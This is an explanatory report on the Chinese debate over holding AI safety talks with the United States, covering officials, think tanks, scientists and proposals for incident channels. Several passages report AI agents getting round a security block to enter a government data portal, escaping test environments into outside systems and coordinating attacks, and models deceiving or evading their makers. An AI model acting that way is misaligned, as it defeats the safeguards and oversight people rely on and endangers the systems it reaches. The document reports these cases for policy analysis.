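# The Chinese domestic debate over engaging the United States on AI safety

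## What is being debated, and who takes part

American and Chinese companies make the world's most capable AI systems. Since 2023, Chinese scholars, officials, editors and engineers have disagreed about whether China should discuss the dangers of those systems with the United States. The debate has continued while the two governments began talks, let them lapse for two years and resumed them. Much of it concerns the terms and venue of talks more than whether to hold them: which dangers to discuss, what China should ask for in return, and whether the two countries should settle these matters between themselves or take them to the United Nations.

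The dangers under debate are mostly frontier risks, meaning severe harms that the most capable AI models could cause or make easier, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. One is loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. Chinese television has reported real incidents that show signs of this. Lu (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, the text of a programme by the state broadcaster CCTV, described how an OpenAI agent gathering Australian health data in June 2026 ran into a security block, found its own way around it and entered a government institute's data portal.

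American trade rules come up in nearly every Chinese discussion of the subject. Since October 2022 the US government has imposed chip controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which American firms may export only with a licence, which Washington usually refuses. Many in China regard both measures as containment, an American effort to stop China's rise, in this case by limiting its technology. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. When the leaders met again two months later, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, still listed AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes.

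Contacts between the two countries run on two tracks. Governments meet in official talks (Track 1). Scholars, former officials and company staff meet in unofficial talks (Track 2), where they can try out ideas without committing anyone. The main official contacts on AI so far are few enough to list:

- **14 May 2024, Geneva:** officials held the first meeting of a government dialogue on AI.
- **November 2024, Lima:** Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
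- **May 2026, Beijing:** Xi and President Trump agreed to open government talks on AI.
- **September 2026, Washington:** the two leaders agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
- **19 November 2026, Shenzhen:** Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control.

The Washington agreement set the next session of the dialogue for November. Gilad Abiri's opinion essay in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), was published on 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, and still described that session as due.

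### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English speakers tend to distinguish. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) says that safety concerns harm in general, while security usually implies an attacker.

One of Xi's sentences shows how *anquan* can be mistranslated. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official account of the Shenzhen meeting from the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to 防范人工智能安全风险, "guard against AI *anquan* risks". On those words alone, he could have meant preventing AI from causing accidents or escaping human control, protecting AI systems and computer networks from hackers and thieves, or keeping AI from endangering political order, which in China includes the rule of the Communist Party. He went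 straight on to say that AI must always remain under human control, which favours the first reading. Protecting Party rule would also be an odd goal to propose to an American president.

In domestic documents, the political meaning of *anquan* often comes first. Hellström's *Security*, in a dictionary of Chinese political terms, defines state security as consolidating the Party's ruling position and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. The rules for chatbots also put politics first. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party and state body that regulates online content and much of AI, released AI standards in March 2025. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, the standards require developers to guard against 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must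 also test their models with at least 2,000 questions, which they update every month. Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time *anquan* appears. The title of one draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, contains the word twice, and the English version has "cybersecurity" for one and "safety" for the other.

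Outside observers disagree about how much of this carries over into talks with foreigners. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which their own English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as a sign that developers in both countries agree on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville objected that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the CAC's standards, and so probably understood the word as the regulator does. His evidence is good on what the regulator means by *anquan* but weaker on what the companies privately mean, since a firm can follow a censorship rule and also worry about runaway systems. Official use of the word has also changed. In an interview with the China Media Project, a specialist pointed out that a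 Party decision of July 2024 used "AI safety" in a passage on public safety, the first time such a senior document had used it for something other than content control. The word's meaning therefore depends largely on who wrote the text and on the context.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

Xi's words and the decisions of the Party's leading bodies carry the most authority. Xinhua publishes the authorised account of his meetings, and lower-ranking officials work from its wording. In its account of the September talks at the White House, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi says that the two countries compete in AI but can also cooperate, that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other, and that they can continue their dialogue on AI. This is firm evidence that the leadership permits talks, but poor evidence of what Chinese negotiators would concede, because these accounts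 give AI only a few sentences.

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, by Yang and Wang, mentions human control of AI in general terms but leaves out armed forces. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two sides also differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced in September that both would call it "super intelligence", Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but in Xinhua's November account only Trump uses that term, while Xi still says "artificial intelligence". American descriptions of the Chinese position should also be read with care. On the morning of the September talks,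 Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to manage it, Roytburg reported.

The ministries below the leadership each handle a different part of the subject. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the May 2026 agreement to open talks. The Ministry of Commerce spoke publicly about the next step, because Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI within the trade negotiations. In CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, the ministry's spokesman calls their exchange the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. Some readers shortened this to "the first AI dialogue", which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva. The CAC decides which AI services may open to the Chinese public. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence and political security service, treats AI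 mainly as a matter of spying, leaks and subversion. A ministry's statement is good evidence of what that ministry does and wants, but not that the others agree. The ministries' relative influence also changes. The specialist whom the China Media Project interviewed thought that the leadership had once left AI to the CAC as a problem of managing public opinion, and had come to see it as a question of national power.

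Party and state media are harder to weigh. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and *Qiushi* is the Party's leading theory journal; editors at both choose their words very carefully. *Global Times*, a tabloid from the *People's Daily* group, is more strident and less authoritative. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to CCTV, comments on dealings with Washington, and foreign analysts read it closely for hints. One way to read these outlets is to separate the official language they repeat from what they add. After Xi said in September that the two countries should not guard against each other, a commentary on the state-run news site China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), repeated his phrase and added a complaint about technology and trade barriers. Six weeks later, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) repeated his formula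 that cooperation should come first, competition should have limits and differences should stay under control. It then accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting exports. The repeated words reflect policy, while the additions show what a state editor considers safe to print, which is less informative but still useful.

State think tanks and universities supply most of the detailed argument. The names that recur are the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state foreign policy think tank; the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a main host of unofficial talks; and an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. A May 2026 newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, collected their views and warned that these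 are not government policy, though they help shape the domestic debate. A proposal from a Tsinghua scholar shows that the idea is permissible and that officials may well hear it, but it does not show whether anyone in power has taken it up. Retired officials such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, are in a similar position but have better connections.

Scientists and companies know the technology best but have the least say over diplomacy. Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has written about advanced AI and its safety since 2015, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. Several leading institutes belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*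 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins to the scientists themselves. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a coalition with limited resources, a design that spares the government from choosing among rival institutes. The association's existence is evidence that senior researchers care about frontier risks and that the state lets them organise, but it is much less certain how far they can influence the Foreign Ministry.

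The last group, online commentators, has no authority, but their posts can show which explanations are popular, or at least which ones the censors allow. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the public debate is quiet because of control, not consent. Silence on a point is therefore weak evidence of agreement at any level.

### Four positions

People who favour talks with Washington believe that the gravest AI risks cross borders and that only China and the United States have the means to manage them. Others believe that the United States uses AI safety as a pretext to contain China and keep it behind. Supporters of the development-first doctrine think that falling behind is the greatest danger to China, so development is its greatest security. Many diplomats and scholars want the rules made at the United Nations, where developing countries have a voice,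 or in bodies open to those countries, such as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026.

One person often holds two of these four positions. The *China Daily* editorial both backs the dialogue and attacks the export limits. Sun Chenghao of CISS wants Beijing and Washington to work out detailed rules for AI and nuclear weapons, and he also wants to bring their existing consensus into the United Nations. Cai Cuihong of the Fudan centre could accurately be quoted in support of three of the four. *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises an essay in which she asks for exchanges with the Americans on incident reporting and model testing, refuses any arrangement that would place China under risk rules written in Washington, and insists that developing countries take part.

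## The case for discussing AI risks with Washington

Chinese experts asked for official talks on AI months before the two governments agreed to hold them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai, who directs the international politics programme at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for a revival of the dialogue that lapsed after Geneva. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Just before Trump's visit in May, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said in an interview that the two sides should hold a "race to the top" on safety and "check brakes before setting off". *China-US launch AI dialogue*, which records all three remarks, takes Xie's as a hint that Beijing would discuss more than the Americans had proposed. Scholars published fuller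 arguments within days of the visit.

Much of their writing is in English, but their arguments don't seem to be tailored to foreign readers. In June 2026, CISS published Chinese versions of essays by two of its scholars, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection on AI in China and the United States. Xiao's argument is nearly the same in both languages, and Sun's is slightly bolder in Chinese. The centre also does research for the Foreign Ministry and other ministries, so officials are probably among its readers.

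### Dangers that cross borders

Supporters of talks first argue that some AI dangers reach a country whatever its own rules are. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) cites two from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than 100 experts. AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier and speeds up the search for weaknesses in software. It could also lower the technical barriers to misusing biology, until small groups or even individuals can do what once took a state laboratory. Xiao writes that neither China nor the United States gains from that. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai Cuihong (2026) of Fudan University makes the same point by quoting the American columnist Thomas Friedman, who warned of "small, malign actors" with powers that only states used to have. Cai adds that both countries are potential targets.

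On this point the Chinese scholars come closest to Washington's stated aims. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the planned talks in May as a way to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. But the agreement may be limited. A serious effort to keep powerful models away from criminals would have to deal with models that anyone can download. Chinese companies publish many of their best models this way, and Cai warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models.

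In September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) described a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xiao, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. She argues that this shows how capable agents have become and why countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. The second conclusion is harder to accept than the first, because the Chinese model was public and an American firm could use it without any agreement between governments.

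The second argument concerns accidents. An AI system may fail because of a technical error, a false output, biased data or an unforeseen interaction with another system. The affected country sees the effects but not the cause. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao writes that where trust is low, officials could assume the failure was deliberate. Because AI systems act fast, officials would have little time to find out otherwise, and they could retaliate and turn the accident into a crisis.

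In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi Haotian of Peking University (2026) argues that military AI which merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up strikes could push a local incident beyond the control of human commanders. Better AI reconnaissance might also let the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear missiles, and the weaker side might feel pressed to use them early if it doubted they would survive a first strike. An opinion article in Beijing Review (2026) argues that operators of drones and underwater vehicles might have too little time to intervene after a machine makes an escalatory move.

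This is a good argument to put to a rival because it doesn't require shared values or a belief in superintelligence. Each government has a selfish reason to explain its own accidents, since otherwise it may face retaliation for something it never intended. The argument is weak on evidence, however, because neither Xiao nor Qi cites a case in which a government mistook an AI failure for a foreign attack.

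### Why a lead does not bring safety

Cai argues that the harder China and the United States each try to secure themselves through a technological lead, as many people in both capitals would recommend, the more insecure both may become unless they share some guardrails. Part of the reason, Xiao explains, is that developers in a race put speed first and governments share less, so each side has more blind spots about its own systems. Each side also begins to see the other's precautions as hostile moves, and officials who propose cooperation look as if they are giving away an advantage.

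Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma, in which two states that want only to be safe frighten each other into arming. The usual remedy is reassurance. Qi thinks the military side of the AI competition is worse, because both countries hope new technology will change the balance in their favour. If Qi is right, reassurance would be less effective, since a state that arms for advantage has no reason to stop when its fears subside. Qi writes that recognising common risks will not by itself break the cycle of suspicion. Qi starts from a more pessimistic view than Cai but also recommends talks.

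### Why these two countries

CICIR, the state foreign policy think tank, makes the boldest claim about the two countries' role when it says that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries to effective rules on AI. The claim appears in *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), a long paper that a group at CICIR's Institute of American Studies published on 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing, as Shi reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The last two international orders, those of 1919 and 1945, both came out of world wars. The paper argues that the present order is breaking down and that China and the United States should get through the change without a third world war. It calls for "constructive strategic stability" in several areas, including AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, it also cites the International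 AI Safety Report on how quickly general-purpose AI is advancing, uses Claude Mythos as an example, and warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises.

Anthropic had disclosed Mythos in April. The model could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own, and the company gave access only to selected users, including the American and British governments. The CICIR group concluded from Mythos that AI risk had become a global problem. Three weeks later Li Yan, who directs the president's office at the same institute, also took the model's powers seriously but concluded that China needs its own technology more urgently than it needs talks. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) calls the restricted release an exclusive club and a step up in technological containment.

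In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) makes a more modest claim than CICIR, that no global framework can work without both countries. This is easier to defend than the claim that only they can produce one. Their companies build the most capable systems, so rules that either country ignored would miss much of the danger. Other countries might still not accept what the two agreed. Sun adds in a companion essay, *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, that many states avoid taking sides but still expect Beijing and Washington to provide some stability.

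The last argument is that talks benefit China. One benefit is that people who meet regularly misunderstand each other less. Xiao, who has taken part in unofficial talks for years, says that many experts on both sides share similar worries about where AI is heading, whatever their politics. The other benefit is influence over the rules for AI. Cai writes that the United States is turning its technical lead into power over those rules. She cites Stanford University's count of notable AI models in 2025, which gave American institutions 59 and Chinese ones 35. If China stayed away, it would leave the rules to others. By September, Xiao thought this was already happening. She wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda or specific objectives for the new dialogue, so the United States was shaping much of the story and many of the proposed topics. Xiao wants the talks to succeed, and her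 criticism of her own government is unusually direct for these texts.

### Three agendas from May 2026

Xiao, Sun and Cai all favour talks, but they would put different things on the table.

Xiao thinks sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and wants to start with narrow topics on which the two countries' interests clearly overlap. Her examples in May were exchanges on how to test AI systems for safety, joint or parallel exercises that simulate an AI failure, work on shared terms, and ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. In March she had written in China-US Focus that "strategic mutual trust" in AI was not a realistic aim and that cooperation should be technical and concentrate on risks. She thinks trust comes last, after officials and experts have got used to working together. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University has a similar approach, and the full title of Zhao (2026),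 *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition*, also calls for "gradual, pragmatic, and modular dialogue".

By September Xiao's list was longer and more specific. She sorted the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and effects on society such as unemployment and harm to children. To limit misuse, she proposed that the two governments name types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities both consider unacceptable. She also wanted a joint technical group to meet regularly about malfunctions.

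Sun starts from the one thing the two countries had already agreed on, the 2024 understanding that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He first suggests that Britain, France and Russia could adopt the same principle, and that China and the United States could then take it to the United Nations. In English he says this would turn a bilateral understanding into a multilateral one, while in Chinese he writes of multilateral norms that are more inclusive and more binding. He would also extend the principle to other strategic weapons, and in the Chinese version he names conventional weapons with great destructive power. He admits that the two sides would have to work out which weapons that covers, and suggests they start with unofficial talks.

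He would also deepen the understanding by dividing nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps of deployment and decision, and asking what AI could do wrong at each one. Sun thinks it is unrealistic to ban AI from the systems that detect attacks and carry nuclear orders, and says the two countries should also consider what benefits it might bring there. He wants them instead to agree on red lines, the particular uses that both would rule out. The *Beijing Review* article calls for the two countries to prohibit any combination of nuclear weapons with autonomous systems. A ban is simpler to state. Sun's approach fits better with what armed forces are likely to do, but negotiators would have to decide which uses to rule out in a complicated system that neither side will show the other.

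Sun's list of non-military topics is very broad, covering loss of control over AI agents, models whose workings nobody can explain, terrorism, deepfakes, unemployment, climate forecasting and the ethics of human identity. He hopes that starting from risks will let the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and not only as technological competitors. One danger of such a long list is that officials could spend a year on climate forecasting alone and treat that as progress.

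Cai puts more weight on the conditions for cooperation than on its topics. Under Cai's conditions, cooperation must be reciprocal, so that one side does not write the standards while the other submits to inspection. It must be limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. It must also stay open to other countries through bodies such as the United Nations and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

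In an August interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she says that good topics involve risks that cross borders, that no country can handle alone, and that the two sides can address without opening their most sensitive technology. She doubts that core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips or military uses will become a focus of cooperation soon, yet a few sentences later she calls preventing military miscalculation the most urgent area of all. The two statements can both hold, since governments can agree on how to behave in a crisis without showing each other their weapons. But the problem she considers most urgent still falls in the field where she expects the least openness.

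### What the scientists fear

The people discussed so far mostly study diplomacy and security. Several Chinese AI scientists fear losing control of AI more than they fear an accident being misread.

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the short or the long term. He said that humanity had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humans, and that finding one could take decades. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said science still had no practical way to keep superintelligence safe. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes both men. MIRI, a Californian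 institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, chose the quotations to show that China is willing to coordinate. They are good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists hold these views, but they don't show how many others share them.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of AI governance, is less apocalyptic but worries about the same thing. In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated, he calls loss of control the most concerning type of AI risk. He particularly fears a cycle in which AI improves itself with no human engineers involved, because nobody could then know how capable it might become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he says. Yet he sees "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present, and thinks this makes China's own leadership all the more important.

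Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has changed his emphasis over the years. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, in 2015 he hoped that humanity might merge into the development of a machine "superbrain", though he allowed that it might be a devil rather than an angel. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. They traced the danger to opaque models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machine "consciousness" that people could not control. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to pause training the largest models for six months. He later said that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp, and preferred faster work on defences.

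Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, worries mainly that safety work is falling behind. Under his "AI-45° Law", safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. His laboratory does some of China's best testing for dangerous capabilities. However, SafeWork-R1, which he presents as safe by design, was trained much like other leading models.

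Most of this material comes from Chinese-language talks and articles for Chinese audiences, so it can hardly be a performance for foreigners. The newsletter does describe parts of the thinking as vague, as if nobody had challenged it hard enough. The differences between these scientists would matter if they ever advised negotiators. Zeng's fears point towards a halt, Xue's towards a ban on automated self-improvement, Huang's towards more spending on defence and Zhou's towards better tests. Only Zhou's remedy fits easily into the agendas of May 2026.

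They have found it easier to agree with their Western colleagues in writing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior scientists from China and the West together to draft joint statements. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now leads a Tsinghua AI institute, signed the first in October 2023, which called for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Both also signed the Beijing statement of March 2024, which set out five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, launch serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this.

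The Shanghai statement of July 2025, which Yao also signed, warned that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to evade their makers' control. It called on governments to require developers to prove that a powerful model is safe before releasing it, to agree on red lines that others can verify, and to fund research into systems that are safe by design. Xiao mentions these dialogues when she argues that the obstacles to official cooperation on misuse are now more political than technical. The statements show that experts from both countries can agree on detailed wording, although the signatories, unlike negotiators, do not have to make concessions.

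### How an incident notification would work

Nearly everyone on this side of the debate wants the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents, and their leaders agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for doing so. Chinese scholars have published enough detail to show how such a channel might work.

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets out of its test environment and begins to probe the software of an American electricity company. The Chinese company notices and tells its own government. This step is not simple. Xiao points out that companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the authority to manage a crisis, and she wants both countries to build better links between these groups. A company might also prefer to keep the incident quiet.

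Officials then decide whether the event is serious enough to report. Xiao's list of reportable events includes major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), published on the day Xi landed in the United States, Sun asks the two governments to name the responsible departments and agree on which incidents require notification. Zhou Bo, his colleague at CISS, wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other, without which each government would report only what suited it.

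If the event qualifies, a designated contact point in Beijing sends a message to its counterpart in Washington. Qi proposes that the two sides use the channel only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly is real, local, faked or still spreading, and leave blame for later. Qi lists five things the message could cover. The table below gives an invented example of each for the electricity case, and the last column shows what the sender would lose by sharing it.

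| What the message covers | Example entry | What it reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | 02:10 to 04:30, Beijing time | How long the sender took to notice |
| Affected sector | Electricity, at least one foreign company | How closely the sender can follow its agent abroad |
| Confidence about the source | High, the traffic came from a Chinese test | That a Chinese system was responsible |
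| Signs of faking | None in the access records so far | What the sender's monitoring can detect |
| Steps to contain it | Test stopped, access keys cancelled | Whether the sender controls its own system |

The American side would then compare the message with its own records, ask questions and, ideally, hold back any response while it did so. It would also have to disclose information. To help the Chinese engineers trace the agent, American officials might need to say which systems it had reached, which would show a rival where the grid is weak. Neither side would have to hand over the model, its training data or its engineering details, all of which Cai wants to protect from outside audits.

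Both governments would gain time in a crisis. Dong Ting of CISS, whose essay in the centre's June collection deals with AI-generated disinformation, uses the hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a crucial letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up a direct link the next year and used it during the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong says the hotline resolved none of their basic disputes but several times gave leaders a few hours before they had to react. Dong proposes adding a similar arrangement to the existing crisis channels between Beijing and Washington, so that neither government responds to a fake video, for instance, before checking it.

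The comparison is useful but leaves out the hardest case, in which a government launches a real attack and uses the same channel to call it an accident. Qi's message allows for a third party that fakes an incident, but not for a sender that lies. The receiver could check some things, such as whether the probing stops when the sender says it has shut the system down, but a clever attacker could arrange that too. A notification works best when the sender is honest and the receiver is unsure, which is probably true of most accidents but certainly not of all attacks.

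A recent episode suggests why both sides might want a private channel anyway. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model. She counts this among the signs of growing distrust. If China had privately notified the Americans first, the reported problem might have been fixed before it led to an accusation.

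### What they refuse, and how anyone would check

The advocates of talks also set limits on what China should accept, and Cai's are the most specific. Cai argues that China can support common testing formats, shared terms and exchanges on method, but cannot treat one country's test results as an international standard. Nor, in Cai's view, should safety testing become an excuse for intrusive audits of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system.

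Sun and Cai also reject a "G2", or club of two. Sun says that cooperation on AI is not meant to create one, and Cai says that global rules cannot belong to a few technological powers. Sun's own plan is slightly at odds with this. He expects China and the United States to become "joint agenda-setters" in practice on AI and nuclear weapons, and other countries may see little difference between that and a G2.

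Xiao, Sun and Cai do not propose that China slow its AI development in return for talks, and Cai says that guardrails must not become new technology barriers. Xiao asks Washington to stop treating every AI governance question as a matter of containment. Some of the scientists have been open to slowing down, but only on equal terms. The pause that Huang and Zeng backed in 2023 applied to laboratories in every country.

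These refusals make the case for talks easier to defend at home, but they also worsen its weakest point, verification. Sun admits that the difficulty of verification and the lack of trust already hamper nuclear arms talks. AI is even harder to verify. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* explains that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, but cannot count algorithms in the same way or discover everything an algorithm can do. The same model may also be used for both research and attack.

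The two governments can compare their terms, hold exercises or report accidents without inspecting each other, which may be one reason Xiao begins with these steps. If they agreed to red lines such as Sun's limits on AI in nuclear command, however, each would want to know that the other was complying. Qi suggests that the two countries might some day share limited information about how they test military AI. The scientists went further in a statement they drafted in Venice in 2024, calling for independent research into verification methods. But Cai's ban on intrusive audits rules out one of the more obvious methods, and neither she nor Sun proposes an alternative.

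## The case that American safety talk serves containment

Many people in China suspect that Americans who talk about AI safety mainly want to keep China behind, and Cai's refusal of intrusive audits reflects this suspicion. She helped write a scholarly version of the charge in 2025, a year before she proposed an agenda for talks. In *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略*, she and Wang Biye argue that Washington now conducts technological competition like a war. They describe export controls, investment reviews, market bans, limits on scientific exchange and technology alliances as a blockade, and they see the old military strategies of attrition, denial, punishment and risk in American policy.

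### How the argument runs

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Washington justifies its restrictions on Chinese technology by appealing to security.
2. The Americans who warn most loudly about AI also ask for tighter restrictions on China.
3. The United States is ahead, so a slowdown would preserve or widen its lead.
4. Talks on AI safety are therefore a trap for China, or at least a cost.

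Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both the national security that American officials cite to defend chip controls and the safety that researchers cite when they warn of runaway AI. This makes it easier to link safety talk to containment in Chinese than in English. Hu Dingkun relies on this overlap in *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (2026), a July commentary in *Science and Technology Daily*. He writes that the United States has been keeping its best models from foreigners in the name of *anquan*. His examples are the export controls that the Commerce Department put on two Anthropic models on 12 June, which for a time shut out all foreign institutions and nationals, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Hu calls this "America First" applied to AI, because it creates an artificial gap between the United States and everyone else.

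A good deal of evidence supports the second step. *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Guancha.cn news article that draws on the *Guardian*, describes a strange alliance in Silicon Valley between AI safety advocates and neoconservatives, who all fear China. Anthropic, for example, has spent millions of dollars lobbying for safety rules and has said it will oppose any policy that might let China overtake the United States. The article also discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 urged the government to reach superintelligence before China through something like the Manhattan Project. Some months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme.

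Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. She adds that Chinese officials have watched Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls, and clearly fear AI safety could serve the same purpose. Xi came close to this view in July 2026, when, according to Thorbecke, he said that AI must always be under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

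### What Dario Amodei asked for

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave these critics their best evidence yet. He published a long essay calling on the AI industry to control the pace of its most advanced work. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

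Hu Xijin, a former editor of *Global Times* and probably China's best-known nationalist commentator, was alarmed partly by the OpenAI agents that had escaped into Hugging Face's systems. He told his readers that about 700 agents broke out of a test environment, set up their own message board, exchanged some 70,000 messages and attacked outside systems together. By his account, OpenAI noticed only in early July, nearly two months after the activity began.

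Amodei proposed slowing down in three stages, which Guancha.cn summarised two days later in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). First, companies would accept safety assessments by outsiders. The leading companies in democracies would then coordinate and adopt common safety standards. Finally, governments with different political systems, in practice Washington and Beijing, would try to coordinate.

He attached conditions to this. Any agreement needed strict verification, because China might gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States held back its AI expecting China to do the same and China did not. At least in the near term, democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

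He also wanted measures to protect that lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He called for a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) and better protection of model weights against theft. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes his prediction that such measures, done well, would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

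Amodei also wrote that slowing AI down worldwide would require cooperation with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed that AI needed some slowing or supervision. In a television interview on 13 September, Amodei said that in the long run everyone should agree on a speed limit, and that they should try even though he did not know whether this was possible.

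### What the ministries said

Asked about the essay at a regular press conference on Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development together. ABC News quotes him as adding that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The rebuke was mild. Guo criticized the tone and the rivalry but did not rule out talks. Ten days later, Xi discussed AI at the White House.

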